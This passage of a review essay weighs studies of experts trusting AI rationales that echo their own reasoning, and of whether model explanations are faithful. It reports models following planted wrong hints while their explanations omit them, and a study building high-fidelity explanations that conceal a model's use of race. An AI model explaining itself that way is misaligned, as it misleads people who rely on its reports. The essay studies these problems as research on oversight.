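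The seven features count words and sentence patterns and don't measure the quality of an argument. The systems won more often than these features predicted, so the researchers conclude that content probably explains part of the preference. This is plausible, since the judges were specialists reading about their own subject. But the unexplained part also includes any aspect of style that the features missed, such as how smoothly an argument moves from the rule to the facts.

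The effect of length also fits the view that experts reward resemblance. If asked why contract law disfavours punitive damages, one professor might say that contract remedies exist to compensate, not to punish, another that people should be free to break a contract if they pay for the loss, and a third that unpredictable awards would make contracts riskier to sign. A longer answer has room for all three reasons, so each professor would find her own in it. A colleague with three minutes to write might give only one. Language models learn from a great deal of legal writing and may tend to give the reasons most lawyers would give, so their answers could resemble a judge's reasoning more closely than a typical colleague's do. Either view could explain a 75% win rate.

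The study's data allow a direct test of whether judges preferred answers that resembled their own, because the judges had also written answers. The supplement uses those answers only to compare how successful and unsuccessful writers judged, and reports no clear relationship. Researchers could take every comparison in which a judge had also answered the question, and have outside lawyers count how many reasons each of the two competing answers shared with the judge's own. If resemblance matters, the closer answer should win more often with that judge than with the other judges who saw the same pair. Because all of them read the same two texts, a difference in quality couldn't explain the result.

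### One casebook and a question from a student

All 16 professors teach from *Studies in Contract Law*, by Ian Ayres, Gregory Klass and Rebecca Stone. They could therefore agree because they apply the same professional standard or because they all know the same cases and phrases. Three of the professors probably wrote the casebook. The paper by Salinas and colleagues lists 16 co-authors from 14 law schools besides Stanford, which suggests that the judges are co-authors, and Ayres, Klass and Stone are among the 16.

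One result counts against the idea that answers won by sounding like the casebook. NotebookLM could consult the casebook and Gemini couldn't, yet NotebookLM won only 42% of their comparisons on questions that the casebook answers. If reviewers favored the casebook's wording, NotebookLM should have had an advantage there. Still, American contracts courses have much in common whatever book they use, and Gemini could have learned the usual cases and arguments from other texts. A stronger test would give the American rules to lawyers trained in another country, who could judge how well an answer applied them without having taught the cases for years.

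The sample also limits how far the result applies. The researchers invited all 60 professors who had recently taught from the book, and 16 took part. Professors at the 14 highest-ranked law schools made up 38% of participants but 22% of those invited. Salinas and colleagues accept that any standard they found belongs to this group and may not be shared by law professors in general.

The judges' choices also reflect both approval of the reasoning and agreement with the answer. In the Alcatraz question, a judge who thinks the winner can claim the prize may reject a well-argued answer that says the opposite. The professors who wrote the questions labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer, although Sanga says in the article from Stanford University that law often lacks a right one. They labelled only ten as unclear, because the legal standard was vague or authority was missing or in conflict.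 The systems did about equally well on both kinds of question, which is some evidence that they weren't winning only by getting conclusions right.

The researchers also set part of the standard. They asked judges to consider clarity, doctrinal accuracy and usefulness for teaching, then choose by overall judgement. No one scored accuracy separately, so the closest thing to a record of legal errors is the harm flags, which are also the judges' opinions. Several earlier evaluations concluded that leading models were not yet acceptable for legal analysis or for advising students. Salinas and colleagues attribute their different result partly to measuring preference instead of accuracy against a fixed marking scheme. One of those earlier studies, whose abstract appears in TaxProf Blog's *Can AI Hold Office Hours?*, treats the accuracy of the models' replies as the critical challenge.

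None of the professors judged an account of how a system had reached its answer. A student who asks about the Alcatraz race wants to understand the law, and a good explanation helps with that however the system produced it. The professors' votes are a sensible guide for choosing a tutor, but a law firm could not use the same kind of vote to learn why a model had recommended settling a case.

### A written standard for intelligence reports

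American intelligence agencies have a written standard for analysis, whereas law professors mostly rely on an unwritten one for their field. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken assessment of Iraq's weapons, Congress required the agencies to adopt standards for analysis. The resulting directive, ICD 203, requires analysts, among other things, to explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. A central office grades finished reports using a marking scheme that describes what counts as poor, fair, good or excellent on almost every point. If a professional standard can override reviewers' private habits, reviewers using a scheme this explicit should give similar marks.

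Marcoci, Burgman and colleagues (2019), in *Better Together*, tested this with 64 reports on invented intelligence problems. The 15 raters were humanities postgraduates, not intelligence analysts. They had marked essays before but had never used the standards. In a two-hour training session, they marked sample reports, compared their marks and agreed on how to interpret the marking scheme. Each then marked all 64 reports alone.

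The researchers measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where a score near 0 means that marks depend on who gives them or on chance, and 1 means that every rater gives a report the same mark. A single rater scored 0.366, which is conventionally considered poor. The average mark of three raters scored 0.608, and the average of all 15 scored 0.897. So the raters all recognised something in the reports, but a single rater's mark reflected it only weakly. In an organisation where one expert signs off each AI rationale, experts could share a standard that has little influence on any particular decision.

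The raters' comments suggest how they came to rely on their own judgement even after training. Some complained of "box-ticking", because the scheme gave credit for separating information under headings even when the writer had done it badly. One pointed out that a report could score highly without addressing the question. The scheme also had no set weights for its criteria, and Marcoci and colleagues suspect that raters applied their own. Part of the problem was the scheme itself, since the reliability of three raters rose from 0.608 to 0.759 when the researchers dropped the criterion on visual information.

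Marcoci and colleagues leave open whether experienced analysts would agree more, because they have used the standards for years, or less, because real intelligence problems are harder than invented ones. *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (2024) describes a narrower task, in which 55 serving officers on an intelligence course rated 40 messages. The information's credibility accounted for 57% of a message's quality as the officers judged it, its relevance for 19% and its directness for 6%. Those weights describe the officers as a group, so individuals could still have disagreed a good deal about which messages were credible.

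Even perfect agreement would not show that the standard is a good one. Marcoci and colleagues did not test whether highly rated reports reached the right conclusions. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that analysts' norms grew out of the ideas of influential insiders and rest only loosely on the science of judgement. They suggest that some recommended practices may make analysis worse. National Intelligence University (2024) is more favourable, reporting that supporters and many critics of ICD 203 agree that it improved on what came before. The same account describes the standards as necessary but not sufficient for good analysis, and as improving the weakest work more than the best.

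On this view, the strength of the Bayesian argument depends on how well a field's standards track the truth, because a match with an expert's reasoning is evidence that a rationale is sound by those standards. Dermatologists can check their standards against biopsies, but analysts may wait years to learn whether an assessment was right, or never find out.

Published studies in which intelligence analysts grade an AI model's rationales are hard to find. *MA-Bench* (2026) is a related source that tests how well language models plan military operations. In one item of its marking scheme, a fictional intelligence summary attributes an action to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence, and a brief loses credit if it presents the attribution as confirmed. A grader can check this by comparing the brief with the summary, without asking how she would have written the brief. Items this specific should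 leave less room for a grader's own habits than a request for an overall judgement, though only a trial with working analysts could show how much less.

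## Does resemblance itself raise approval?

A dermatologist may rate a model highly after reading its rationale because it reached the same diagnosis she did, or because it gave the same reasons. Researchers often treat both reactions as a preference for AI that thinks like its user, but most of their experiments vary only the model's answer. To isolate the effect of shared reasons, they would need to look at cases where the expert and the model agree on the answer.

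If experts favour explanations only for reaching the answer they would give, a developer can get a fair ranking by asking them to compare several explanations of the same answer. If they also favour explanations that share their reasoning, the ranking will still depend on who did the grading.

### When the model reaches the reviewer's answer

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) gave written cases to mental health professionals and psychology students who knew the field's assessment and triage procedures. A mock AI system offered advice on the patients. Participants trusted and accepted the advice more readily when it matched their own first diagnosis and professional intuition. Those who claimed more expertise were especially sceptical of advice that contradicted them. Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, but it could also be good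 judgement.

*'Just like I thought'* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports a similar experiment with Dutch police officers, which also tested whether explanations made a difference. In an online survey, officers imagined helping to seal off the area around a burglary, a cash-machine robbery or a stabbing. A mock system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, predicted the offenders' escape routes and recommended one of two places to wait. The researchers had interviewed officers beforehand to learn which place they would expect. For the robbery, officers expected the place near the highway, because people who rob cash machines usually escape by highway in fast cars.

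The experiment randomly varied whether the system recommended the expected place and whether it explained its recommendation. The 124 officers completed 294 scenarios in total, and after each one they rated their trust in the recommendation from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

| Recommended place | No explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Unexpected | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Expected | 5.26 | 5.25 |

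Recommending the place officers expected raised their trust by 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), a modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation. Trust in unexpected recommendations was still well above the midpoint of 4, although Selten and colleagues write that officers only trust recommendations that confirm what they already thought. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation, but the data barely rule out no relationship.

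The effect of a recommendation matching an officer's own choice may be larger than 0.38 points, because the researchers did not ask officers to choose a place before seeing the recommendation. Officers rated the expected places as fitting their judgement better, by 0.64 standard deviations, but with a difference of that size, many could still have chosen the other place. The figure may also be too high, because among officers who saw no explanation, those who received the expected recommendation reported more trust in technology generally. The researchers suggest that the recommendation itself may have caused this.

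Explanations raised trust by 0.13 points on average, with an interval from −0.13 to 0.40. This isn't clear evidence of an effect, but it doesn't rule out one as large as the effect of agreement.

In the table, officers who saw the expected recommendation, the highway location, with an explanation reported average trust of 5.25, compared with 5.26 among those who saw it without one. The explanation was that robbers often flee by highway, which officers had also said in the interviews, so the first group probably saw their own reason as well as their own answer. This suggests that reading their own reason adds little to officers' trust when the recommendation is already the one they expect. But officers can easily think of that reason when they see the highway location, so the explanation may have told them nothing new. A better comparison would have given some officers a different, equally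 good reason for the same location.

### Degrees of agreement among pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues chose a task with numerical answers so they could measure how closely a model agreed with an expert, whereas diagnoses and locations either match or don't. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with at least 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts estimated again while seeing a model's estimate.

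The researchers first looked at cases where the final estimate was wrong by more than five percentage points and the expert and the model had erred in the same direction. For each extra point between the model's figure and the expert's first estimate, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the model's figure. An expert who always moved 39% of the way towards the model would leave 61% of the gap, whatever its size, and would produce the same coefficient without any bias. The result therefore doesn't show that experts ignore a model that disagrees with them.

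Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report a second analysis, which estimates how much weight the experts gave to the model's figure and to their own first estimate. When the two were within 15 points of each other, the model's figure had a weight of 0.60 and the expert's estimate had 0.25. When they were further apart, the weights were 0.43 and 0.47. The experts were also more confident when the model's figure was close to theirs, at 3.87 on a five-point scale compared with 3.24.

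These weights probably exaggerate the difference. The researchers limited the close cases to those where the first estimate, the model and the final estimate all erred in the same direction, but did not apply this restriction to the distant cases. It is also hard to tell whether the first estimate or the model's figure influenced the final estimate more when the two are close together. A simpler measure is the expert's change divided by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the model's figure. An expert who starts at 40%, sees a model's figure of 50% and settles on 46% scores 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.6. The average was 0.55 for close figures and 0.49 for distant ones, a small difference in the expected direction.

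Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Under time pressure, the average score on this measure rose from 0.49 to 0.55, so the experts relied more on the model. The coefficient, 0.61 overall, was 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it, and the researchers infer that time pressure weakened confirmation bias. A simpler interpretation is that hurried experts moved further towards the model in every case, which alone would lower the coefficient.

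The largest gap in trust comes from Chanda and colleagues' study of moles. On a scale from 1 to 10, clinicians' average trust in the model's decision was 7.55 when they shared its diagnosis and 4.8 when they didn't. Part of this gap probably arises because trust makes clinicians more likely to agree. The study counted 78% of cases as agreement, which is consistent with the diagnoses clinicians gave while seeing the model's answer. A clinician who trusted the model could have changed her diagnosis to match it, and her case would then be counted as agreement with a high trust score.

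### A model that shares the expert's priorities

An expert who sees several of a model's decisions can start to guess the reasons for them. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues studied general tasks, such as estimating people's ages from photographs, and found that people regarded a machine as more accurate, useful and predictable when its mistakes resembled human ones. Such a machine seems familiar even though it has given no reasons.

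*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) concerns triage of critical casualties, where there is often no single right answer and experts disagree. *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, presents results on the same subject from In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme aims to make an AI system decide as a particular expert would.

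The researchers recruited military medical staff, mostly combat medics, and tested their priorities in hard triage decisions. They assessed how far each person favoured members of their own unit, considered patients' moral responsibility for the incident, protected their own safety, and left current patients to search for others. Participants then saw decisions by several AI systems, some matched to their priorities and some opposed, and by an unadjusted system.

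Trust rose with similarity. The correlation was 0.22 when the researchers matched a single priority (189 ratings by 63 people) and 0.23 when they matched several (256 ratings by 64 people). When participants had to put one system in charge, they chose the matched system over the unadjusted one 85% of the time.

When a triage problem has no single right answer, agreement is weaker evidence that a model is right, so the medics' preference for similar systems is harder to explain as a judgement about accuracy. The preference may still be reasonable, because a medic who would never put her own unit's wounded first has a good reason not to hand over to a system that does. She is judging the system's values, as far as she can infer them from its choices. The experiment doesn't show how she would react if a system made the decision she preferred but gave reasons she would not have given.

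### When the model gives the reviewer's reasons

The study by Chanda and colleagues again comes closest to testing shared reasons. The 116 participants who completed it were 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 dermatologists in training and a nurse who specialised in skin-cancer screening. Of these, 109 worked through the same 15 images in each of three phases, at least two weeks apart, without being told that the images repeated. The other seven came from a pilot study and joined at the second phase.

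In the first phase, participants diagnosed each mole without help, chose their reasons from a list of recognised features and marked where they saw them. In the second, they saw the model's diagnosis, diagnosed the mole again and rated their trust in the model's decision from 1 to 10. In the third, they did the same but also saw the model's reasons, drawn from the same list, and outlines on the image showing where it had found each feature.

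To measure how closely the model's reasons matched a clinician's, the researchers used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, the measure they had also used to compare clinicians with each other. If C is the set of reasons the clinician chose in the first phase and M is the set the model gave, the overlap is

2 × |C ∩ M| / (|C| + |M|).

Suppose a clinician chooses thick branched lines, grey patterns and black dots at the edge of the mole, and the model's explanation lists thick branched lines and white lines. They share one reason, so the overlap is 2 × 1 / (3 + 2) = 0.4. Without the white lines, the overlap would have been 2 × 1 / (3 + 1) = 0.5. An extra reason that the clinician didn't choose therefore lowers the score, even if it is sound.

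The average overlap between a clinician's reasons and the model's was 0.27, almost the same as between two clinicians' reasons. This was partly by design, since the researchers had trained the model on reasons and image regions that 14 dermatologists had marked.

Chanda and colleagues report that showing the reasons increased trust by a mean of 17.52%, but the average trust rating rose only from about 6.7 to just under 7. The percentage is presumably an average of the percentage changes for individual images, which would inflate it because a rise from 1 to 2 counts as 100% while a fall from 2 to 1 counts as only −50%. Every participant also saw the version with reasons last, so growing familiarity with the system could have contributed to the increase.

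To see whether shared reasons mattered, the researchers took the 871 cases in which the clinician and the model agreed on the diagnosis. They calculated the rank correlation between overlap in reasons and trust, where 1 means that both put the cases in the same order and 0 means that the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.087, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.15.

This result alone doesn't show that clinicians responded to the model's reasons. Some moles are easy to diagnose, and in those cases a clinician might both choose the obvious features and trust any model that gives the obvious diagnosis. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with the trust ratings from the second phase, when clinicians had not seen the model's reasons. If easy cases explained the result, the correlation should have been about the same. It was −0.05, with an interval from −0.10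 to 0.01. Overlap seems to have been associated with higher trust only when clinicians could see the model's reasons.

### How small a correlation of 0.087 is

The squared correlation is 0.0076, so overlap accounts for less than 1% of the variation in how the cases rank on trust. Suppose two cases are picked at random and the one with more overlap is predicted to have the higher trust rating. If the ratings followed a bell curve and had no ties, this prediction would be right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At the top of the confidence interval, it would be right 55% of the time.

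The published figures imply that trust ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.9 points when reviewers agreed with the model's diagnosis. Among those cases, an overlap one standard deviation higher would be associated with roughly a sixth of a point more trust. By comparison, agreeing with the diagnosis was associated with 2.75 points more.

The small average also combines opposite results for the two diagnoses. The correlation was 0.23 when the clinician and the model agreed on melanoma, but −0.1 when they agreed that the mole was harmless. In the harmless cases, clinicians trusted the model slightly less when its reasons were closer to theirs. The paper gives the number of melanoma cases as 366 in one place and 567 in another, but only 366 fits the total of 871.

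Chanda and colleagues offer an explanation for the result on harmless moles. The model's most common reason for calling a mole harmless was "melanoma simulator", meaning a harmless mole that looks like a melanoma. One of the dermatologists who annotated the training images had used this label for most of the harmless moles, but many participants disagreed with it. This could explain the lack of a positive correlation, because overlap varies little when few clinicians choose the model's reason, but it doesn't explain a negative one. If clinicians had distrusted the model for giving a reason they rejected, trust would have been lowest where overlap was lowest, which is a positive correlation.

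Even the melanoma result can be explained without assuming that reviewers like their own reasons. By the Bayesian argument in the previous section, a match between the model's reasons and a reviewer's is also evidence that the model's reasons are sound. The researchers did not hold soundness constant, so reviewers may have been responding to soundness rather than resemblance.

Disagreement about the diagnosis may also have affected the results. The number of matching cases was 871 in the third phase and 866 in the second, which suggests that the researchers counted the diagnosis each clinician gave in that phase, after seeing the model's. Some of those clinicians would have started with the opposite diagnosis and chosen reasons for it, so their overlap with the model would be close to zero. If they still had some doubts after changing their minds, their low trust would reflect the original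 disagreement. Restricting the analysis to clinicians who agreed with the model from the start would remove this problem.

The confidence interval may also be too narrow. The 871 ratings came from at most 109 people, and ratings by the same person tend to be alike, so they carry less information than 871 independent ratings would.

There is less evidence from other doctors. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Wysocki and colleagues of decisions about whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. Participants used a model's explanations to justify what they had already decided, but kept their view when the explanations contradicted it. This suggests that people use explanations selectively. But an explanation that contradicts a decision usually supports a different one, so here too it is hard to separate the effect of the model's answer from the effect of its reasons.

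### Law students and a model that used race

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) kept the model the same and varied the reasons that people saw. They studied bail decisions, in which an American judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at liberty. They showed 37 facts recorded about defendants to 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The students marked which facts a model should use to predict whether someone would flee or commit another crime, and which it should leave out. All agreed that it should leave out race and gender. They most wanted it to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

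Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model to violate these expectations. Its if-then rules used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted it to use. It predicted correctly for 83% of the defendants in a test set. The researchers generated three explanations of the model with a program that searches for simple rules imitating a model's verdicts, specifying which facts to include and which to avoid. One explanation cited race, gender and the two facts the students wanted, another cited only the latter two of these four, and the third cited none of them.

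The rules in all three explanations gave the same verdict as the model for between 97.3% and 98.9% of defendants, a share known as the explanation's fidelity. An explanation can match the model this closely without including race because other facts about a defendant carry much of the same information. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with an extreme case in which a permitted fact x₁ and a forbidden fact x₂ always have the same value. If the model predicts 1 whenever x₂ ≥ 0 and the explanation predicts 1 whenever x₁ ≥ 0, they agree on every defendant, so the explanation has 100% fidelity even though it leaves out the fact that the model uses.

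Forty-one of the students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it. The researchers had warned them that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. The table gives the percentage who said yes.

| Reasons shown | Without the two expected facts | With the two expected facts |
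|---|---|---|
| With race and gender | 9.1% (the model's own rules) | 10% |
| Without race and gender | 70% | 88% |

Most of the increase came from leaving out race and gender. Omitting them raised approval from 9.1% to 70% when the explanation lacked the expected facts, and from 10% to 88% when it included them. Adding the expected facts raised approval by 18 points when race and gender were absent, but made almost no difference when they were present. The students' written comments also suggested that most of them based their decision on whether race and gender were included.

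The four groups averaged about ten students each. Lakkaraju and Bastani don't give the group sizes, but the percentages look like one student in 11, one in 10, seven in 10 and seven in eight, which would account for 39 of the 41 students. With groups this small, the difference between 70% and 88% is weak evidence that the expected facts had an effect. If they had none, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance more than half the time. The difference between 10% and 70% would occur by chance about once in 50 times, and the matching rise in the other column makes chance an even less likely explanation.

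In the paper's headline result, the most successful explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. This figure depends heavily on the one student who trusted the model after seeing its actual rules. A second such student would have roughly halved it. The safer finding is that most students rejected the model when they saw race and gender and accepted it when they didn't.

This finding doesn't show whether the law students preferred their own reasons or applied a professional standard, because they had been taught that bail decisions should not depend on race and would have rejected the model either way. The effect of the expected facts is closer to a test of resemblance, but these facts were the group's most popular choices, which an individual student may not have shared. The researchers could have tested resemblance by comparing each student's answer with the facts that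 student had marked as relevant.

The experiment suggests that experts may reject an explanation because of one unacceptable reason, but mind little if a reason they favour is missing. The Dice measure would not capture this difference, because it counts unacceptable and merely unfamiliar reasons alike as mismatches. In the study of moles, some clinicians may have thought "melanoma simulator" was wrong, while others would simply have chosen a different reason, and these reactions could have affected trust very differently.

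The remaining six students could question the model through an interactive version of the program, asking, for example, how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. With so few people, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. But the result makes sense, because these students could look for the reasons that the most popular explanations had left out.

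### The size of each effect

The studies used different scales, so the next table converts their results to a common one. It shows how often a closer match would be rated higher than a more distant one, with 50% meaning that closeness makes no difference. The figures are rough calculations from the published averages, spreads and correlations, and they assume that ratings are normally distributed with no ties.

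| What matched | Raters | How often the closer match would get the higher trust rating |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, in Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology clinicians | 83% |
| Recommended place, in Selten and colleagues | Police officers | 59% |
| Priorities in triage, in McVay and colleagues | Military medical staff | 57% |
| Reasons, when both diagnosed melanoma, in Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology clinicians | 58% |
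| Reasons, when both called the mole harmless, in Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology clinicians | 47% |
| Reasons, both diagnoses together, in Chanda and colleagues | Dermatology clinicians | 53% |

The effect of answer agreement is well established. Studies have found it among mental health professionals, police officers, pathologists and dermatologists. In the police study, the researchers assigned the recommendations at random, so agreement probably caused the extra trust. The size of the effect is less certain. The 83% figure is likely too high, because some clinicians adopted the model's diagnosis after seeing it. The 59% figure may be too low, because the researchers had to guess which place each officer would choose.

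A forbidden reason appears to have a large effect. Law students who saw race and gender differed from those who didn't by about 60 to 80 percentage points. But this estimate comes from some 40 students and a single model, and race is an extreme example. An expert might react much less strongly to a reason that is merely weak.

Only one study provides evidence that shared reasons raise approval once the answer is settled. The effect was very small overall, and it was positive for one diagnosis and negative for the other. The best estimate is a small positive effect, but finding no effect would not be surprising.

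The true effect could also be larger than the study suggests. Clinicians chose their reasons at least four weeks before they rated the model's, and some would have chosen differently on the later date, which weakens the measured correlation. If half of the variation in measured overlap were such noise, a true correlation of about 0.12 would appear as 0.087. A fixed list of reasons may also omit much of what makes reasoning feel familiar, such as which sign comes first or how much weight it gets. Finally, the clinicians rated their trust in the model's decision. If they had graded the explanation instead, they might have distinguished more sharply between familiar and unfamiliar reasons.

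## Do explanations that look right describe how the model decided?

A slight preference among experts for explanations that match their own reasoning would do little harm if convincing explanations were usually faithful. A dermatologist who approved a convincing rationale would then usually be approving an accurate account of the model's decision.

Researchers can't look up a model's true reasons and compare them with its explanation, so they test explanations indirectly. In intervention tests, they change the input or the model's written reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the explanation implies. For example, they could wipe the ink off a mole, photograph it again and see whether the model's answer changes. In prediction tests, they check whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions, a property called simulatability.

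### Redacting the facts a model cites

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial models (ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5) that newer versions have since replaced. The models answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection in the style of American medical licensing exams. They had to explain each answer in at most five steps and support every step with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then replaced one quotation at a time with "REDACTED" and asked the question again.

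Their measure, causal density, is the share of steps whose redaction changes the answer, averaged over all the questions. If the explanation for question i has Tᵢ steps, and redacting kᵢ of them changes the answer, then over N questions

causal density = (k₁/T₁ + k₂/T₂ + … + k_N/T_N) / N.

One question describes a six-month-old boy with repeated bacterial infections, light skin and silver hair, whose white blood cells contain large bubbles full of microbes. The correct answer is Chediak-Higashi syndrome, a rare inherited disorder. A model's explanation had three steps, which quoted the infections, the skin and hair, and the blood cells. If the model's answer changed only when the description of the blood cells was redacted, the question would score 1/3.

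The three models averaged between 0.10 and 0.12, so about nine in ten redactions left the answer unchanged. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that the stated reasoning often doesn't drive the answer.

Although the researchers describe the test as removing steps of reasoning, they redacted text from the question, and the model could reason afresh about what remained. The test therefore shows whether the model could reach its answer without each quoted fact. It doesn't quite show even that in the boy's case, because the researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections" from the first sentence but kept the next, which mentions that he has been in hospital several times because of bacterial infections. The model had lost almost no information, so an unchanged answer wouldn't show whether the infections had mattered.

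A thorough redaction can also leave the answer unchanged when the explanation is faithful. The boy's silver hair and his blood cells both point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome, so a paediatrician who relied on both would reach the same diagnosis with either one hidden, even though both were among her reasons. Afolabi and colleagues accept that redacting one step at a time misses such combinations and gives only a lower bound on the influence of the cited facts.

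They also found that redaction corrected 14% to 31% of wrong answers and turned 5% to 11% of right answers wrong, and they count this difference as likely evidence of unfaithfulness. For the wrong answers, it suggests that the explanations were faithful. If hiding a cited fact changes the answer, the fact was probably helping to produce it, so an explanation that cited it accurately described how the model reached its wrong answer. The rates for wrong answers are also imprecise, because each model got only 8 to 14 questions wrong.

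### Hints that the explanation leaves out

The same researchers got clearer evidence by ending each question with a hint that named a wrong option as the correct answer. For the boy with silver hair, the hint named leukocyte adhesion deficiency, another inherited immune disorder. The models had to give their reasoning in two to four sentences, and a program searched these for phrases such as "based on the hint".

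| Model | Correct with no hint | Correct with a wrong hint | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Nearly all the answers that matched the hint were ones the model had not given without it, so a faithful explanation would have mentioned the hint. This holds even though following the hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the answer may know it. A model that chose leukocyte adhesion deficiency because of the hint could have cited the boy's infections, which also fit that disorder. A doctor reading that explanation would see a plausible medical reason for a wrong diagnosis, but no mention of the hint that led to it.

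The program may have missed subtle references to the hint, although its results matched the researchers' own reading of a sample. Claude followed the wrong hint about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. When it did mention the hint, readers could see what caused the error.

In another test, the researchers tried to sway the models with three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B. The models then wrongly chose B on only 1% or 2% of questions, so there was no influence for their explanations to omit. The hint experiment, however, shows that a plausible medical rationale can omit the decisive influence. It can't show how often this happens in clinics, because that depends on how often real cases contain an equally strong influence, such as a referral letter that already names a diagnosis.

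The hint experiment also cannot show whether doctors would notice, because the five physicians Afolabi and colleagues recruited saw none of its rationales. They instead rated the models' answers to 30 questions that patients had posted on an online forum, scoring them for logical consistency, medical accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm. The paper describes these ratings as assessments of faithfulness, but no one had tested whether the answers were faithful. The physicians gave all three models about 4 out of 5 for logical consistency, but that score reflects how the answers read and doesn't show how the models produced them.

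### Are explanations of correct answers less faithful?

A reviewer might think an explanation safer to believe when the answer is correct. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, report the reverse. They asked six models 150 MedQA questions and had each model list the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again. The score for a question is

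(cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer) / (all cited concepts).

In one worked case, a newborn girl has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a malformed heart, and her mother took lithium early in the pregnancy. GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone and cited five factors: the girl's facial features, her heart defect, her mother's use of drugs and alcohol, a genetic disorder called DiGeorge syndrome, and an underactive parathyroid gland. Deleting the heart defect, the syndrome or the gland problem changed the answer, but deleting the facial features or the drug and alcohol use didn't, so the score was 3/5 = 0.6.

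Across all the models, deleting a cited concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models reach some correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

But easy questions could produce the same pattern even if the models took no shortcuts. An easy question often contains several signs that point to the same answer, so deleting one changes nothing, and models answer most easy questions correctly. The scores did rise with difficulty. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, averaged 0.035 on the easiest questions and 0.382 on the hardest.

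Random variation could also raise the scores for wrong answers. Suppose a model gives its usual answer in seven runs out of ten. If it answers the same question twice, the two answers will differ at least 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A researcher who deleted a concept between the two runs could wrongly conclude that the deletion changed the answer. Scores were higher on questions where a model's answers varied more, with a correlation of −0.47 between consistency and score. To separate the effect of deletion from this variation, the researchers would need to know how often each model changed its answer with nothing deleted.

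In the newborn's case, too, it isn't clear what the researchers deleted when they removed the concepts of DiGeorge syndrome and an underactive gland, or why the answer changed. The published summary of the question mentions neither concept, except indirectly in the answer option about parathyroid hormone.

They also asked each model the same question ten times and compared the lists of concepts it cited. On average, two of a model's lists shared only 3% to 14% of their combined concepts, although the model usually gave the same answer. Different wording for the same idea may explain some of this. Even so, a dermatologist who approves one rationale may be approving one of several the model could have given with the same diagnosis.

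### Choosing the sentence that mattered

Even when a model's written reasoning influences what follows, readers may misjudge which parts did so. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested this on 80 people with university degrees. Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written chains of thought for 15 school maths problems. The researchers deleted one sentence at a time and had the model regenerate a later sentence, with randomness switched off. If the new sentence had a different meaning from the original, they concluded that the deleted sentence had influenced the original.

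Participants read a chain of thought up to a marked sentence and tried to identify which one of four earlier sentences had influenced it. As a clue, they saw how the marked sentence would have begun without the influential sentence. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Neither a scientific background nor experience with AI made a detectable difference, and people who spent longer on a question did no better. When at least half of the participants agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time.

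In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the marked sentence gives the length of each sprint. The sentence that influenced it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without that sentence, the model began to plan its calculation instead of stating the length. The earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, looks like an obvious explanation, but deleting it changed nothing important, presumably because the model could still read the length in the problem itself.

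A phrase like "let me look closely" can change the order of the sentences in a chain of thought, but a reviewer wouldn't normally call that a reason. A dermatologist would hardly care about it, and wants to know whether the pigment network or the ink on the skin decided the diagnosis. The experiment by Levy and colleagues shows that people can't reliably trace how one sentence of a chain of thought leads to the next. They might do better at identifying the facts that determined the final answer, which the experiment didn't test.

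Participants also scored much higher on DeepSeek-R1's texts (37.8%) than on Qwen3-32B's (20.9%). The Qwen3-32B score is worse than guessing, so something in those texts led participants to the wrong sentences. With only 50 questions in total, a few unusual questions could account for much of the difference between the models.

The participants were not reviewing work in a professional field and did not have to approve anything. But the maths was well within their ability, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely to explain their scores.

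### Convincing explanations and predictable answers

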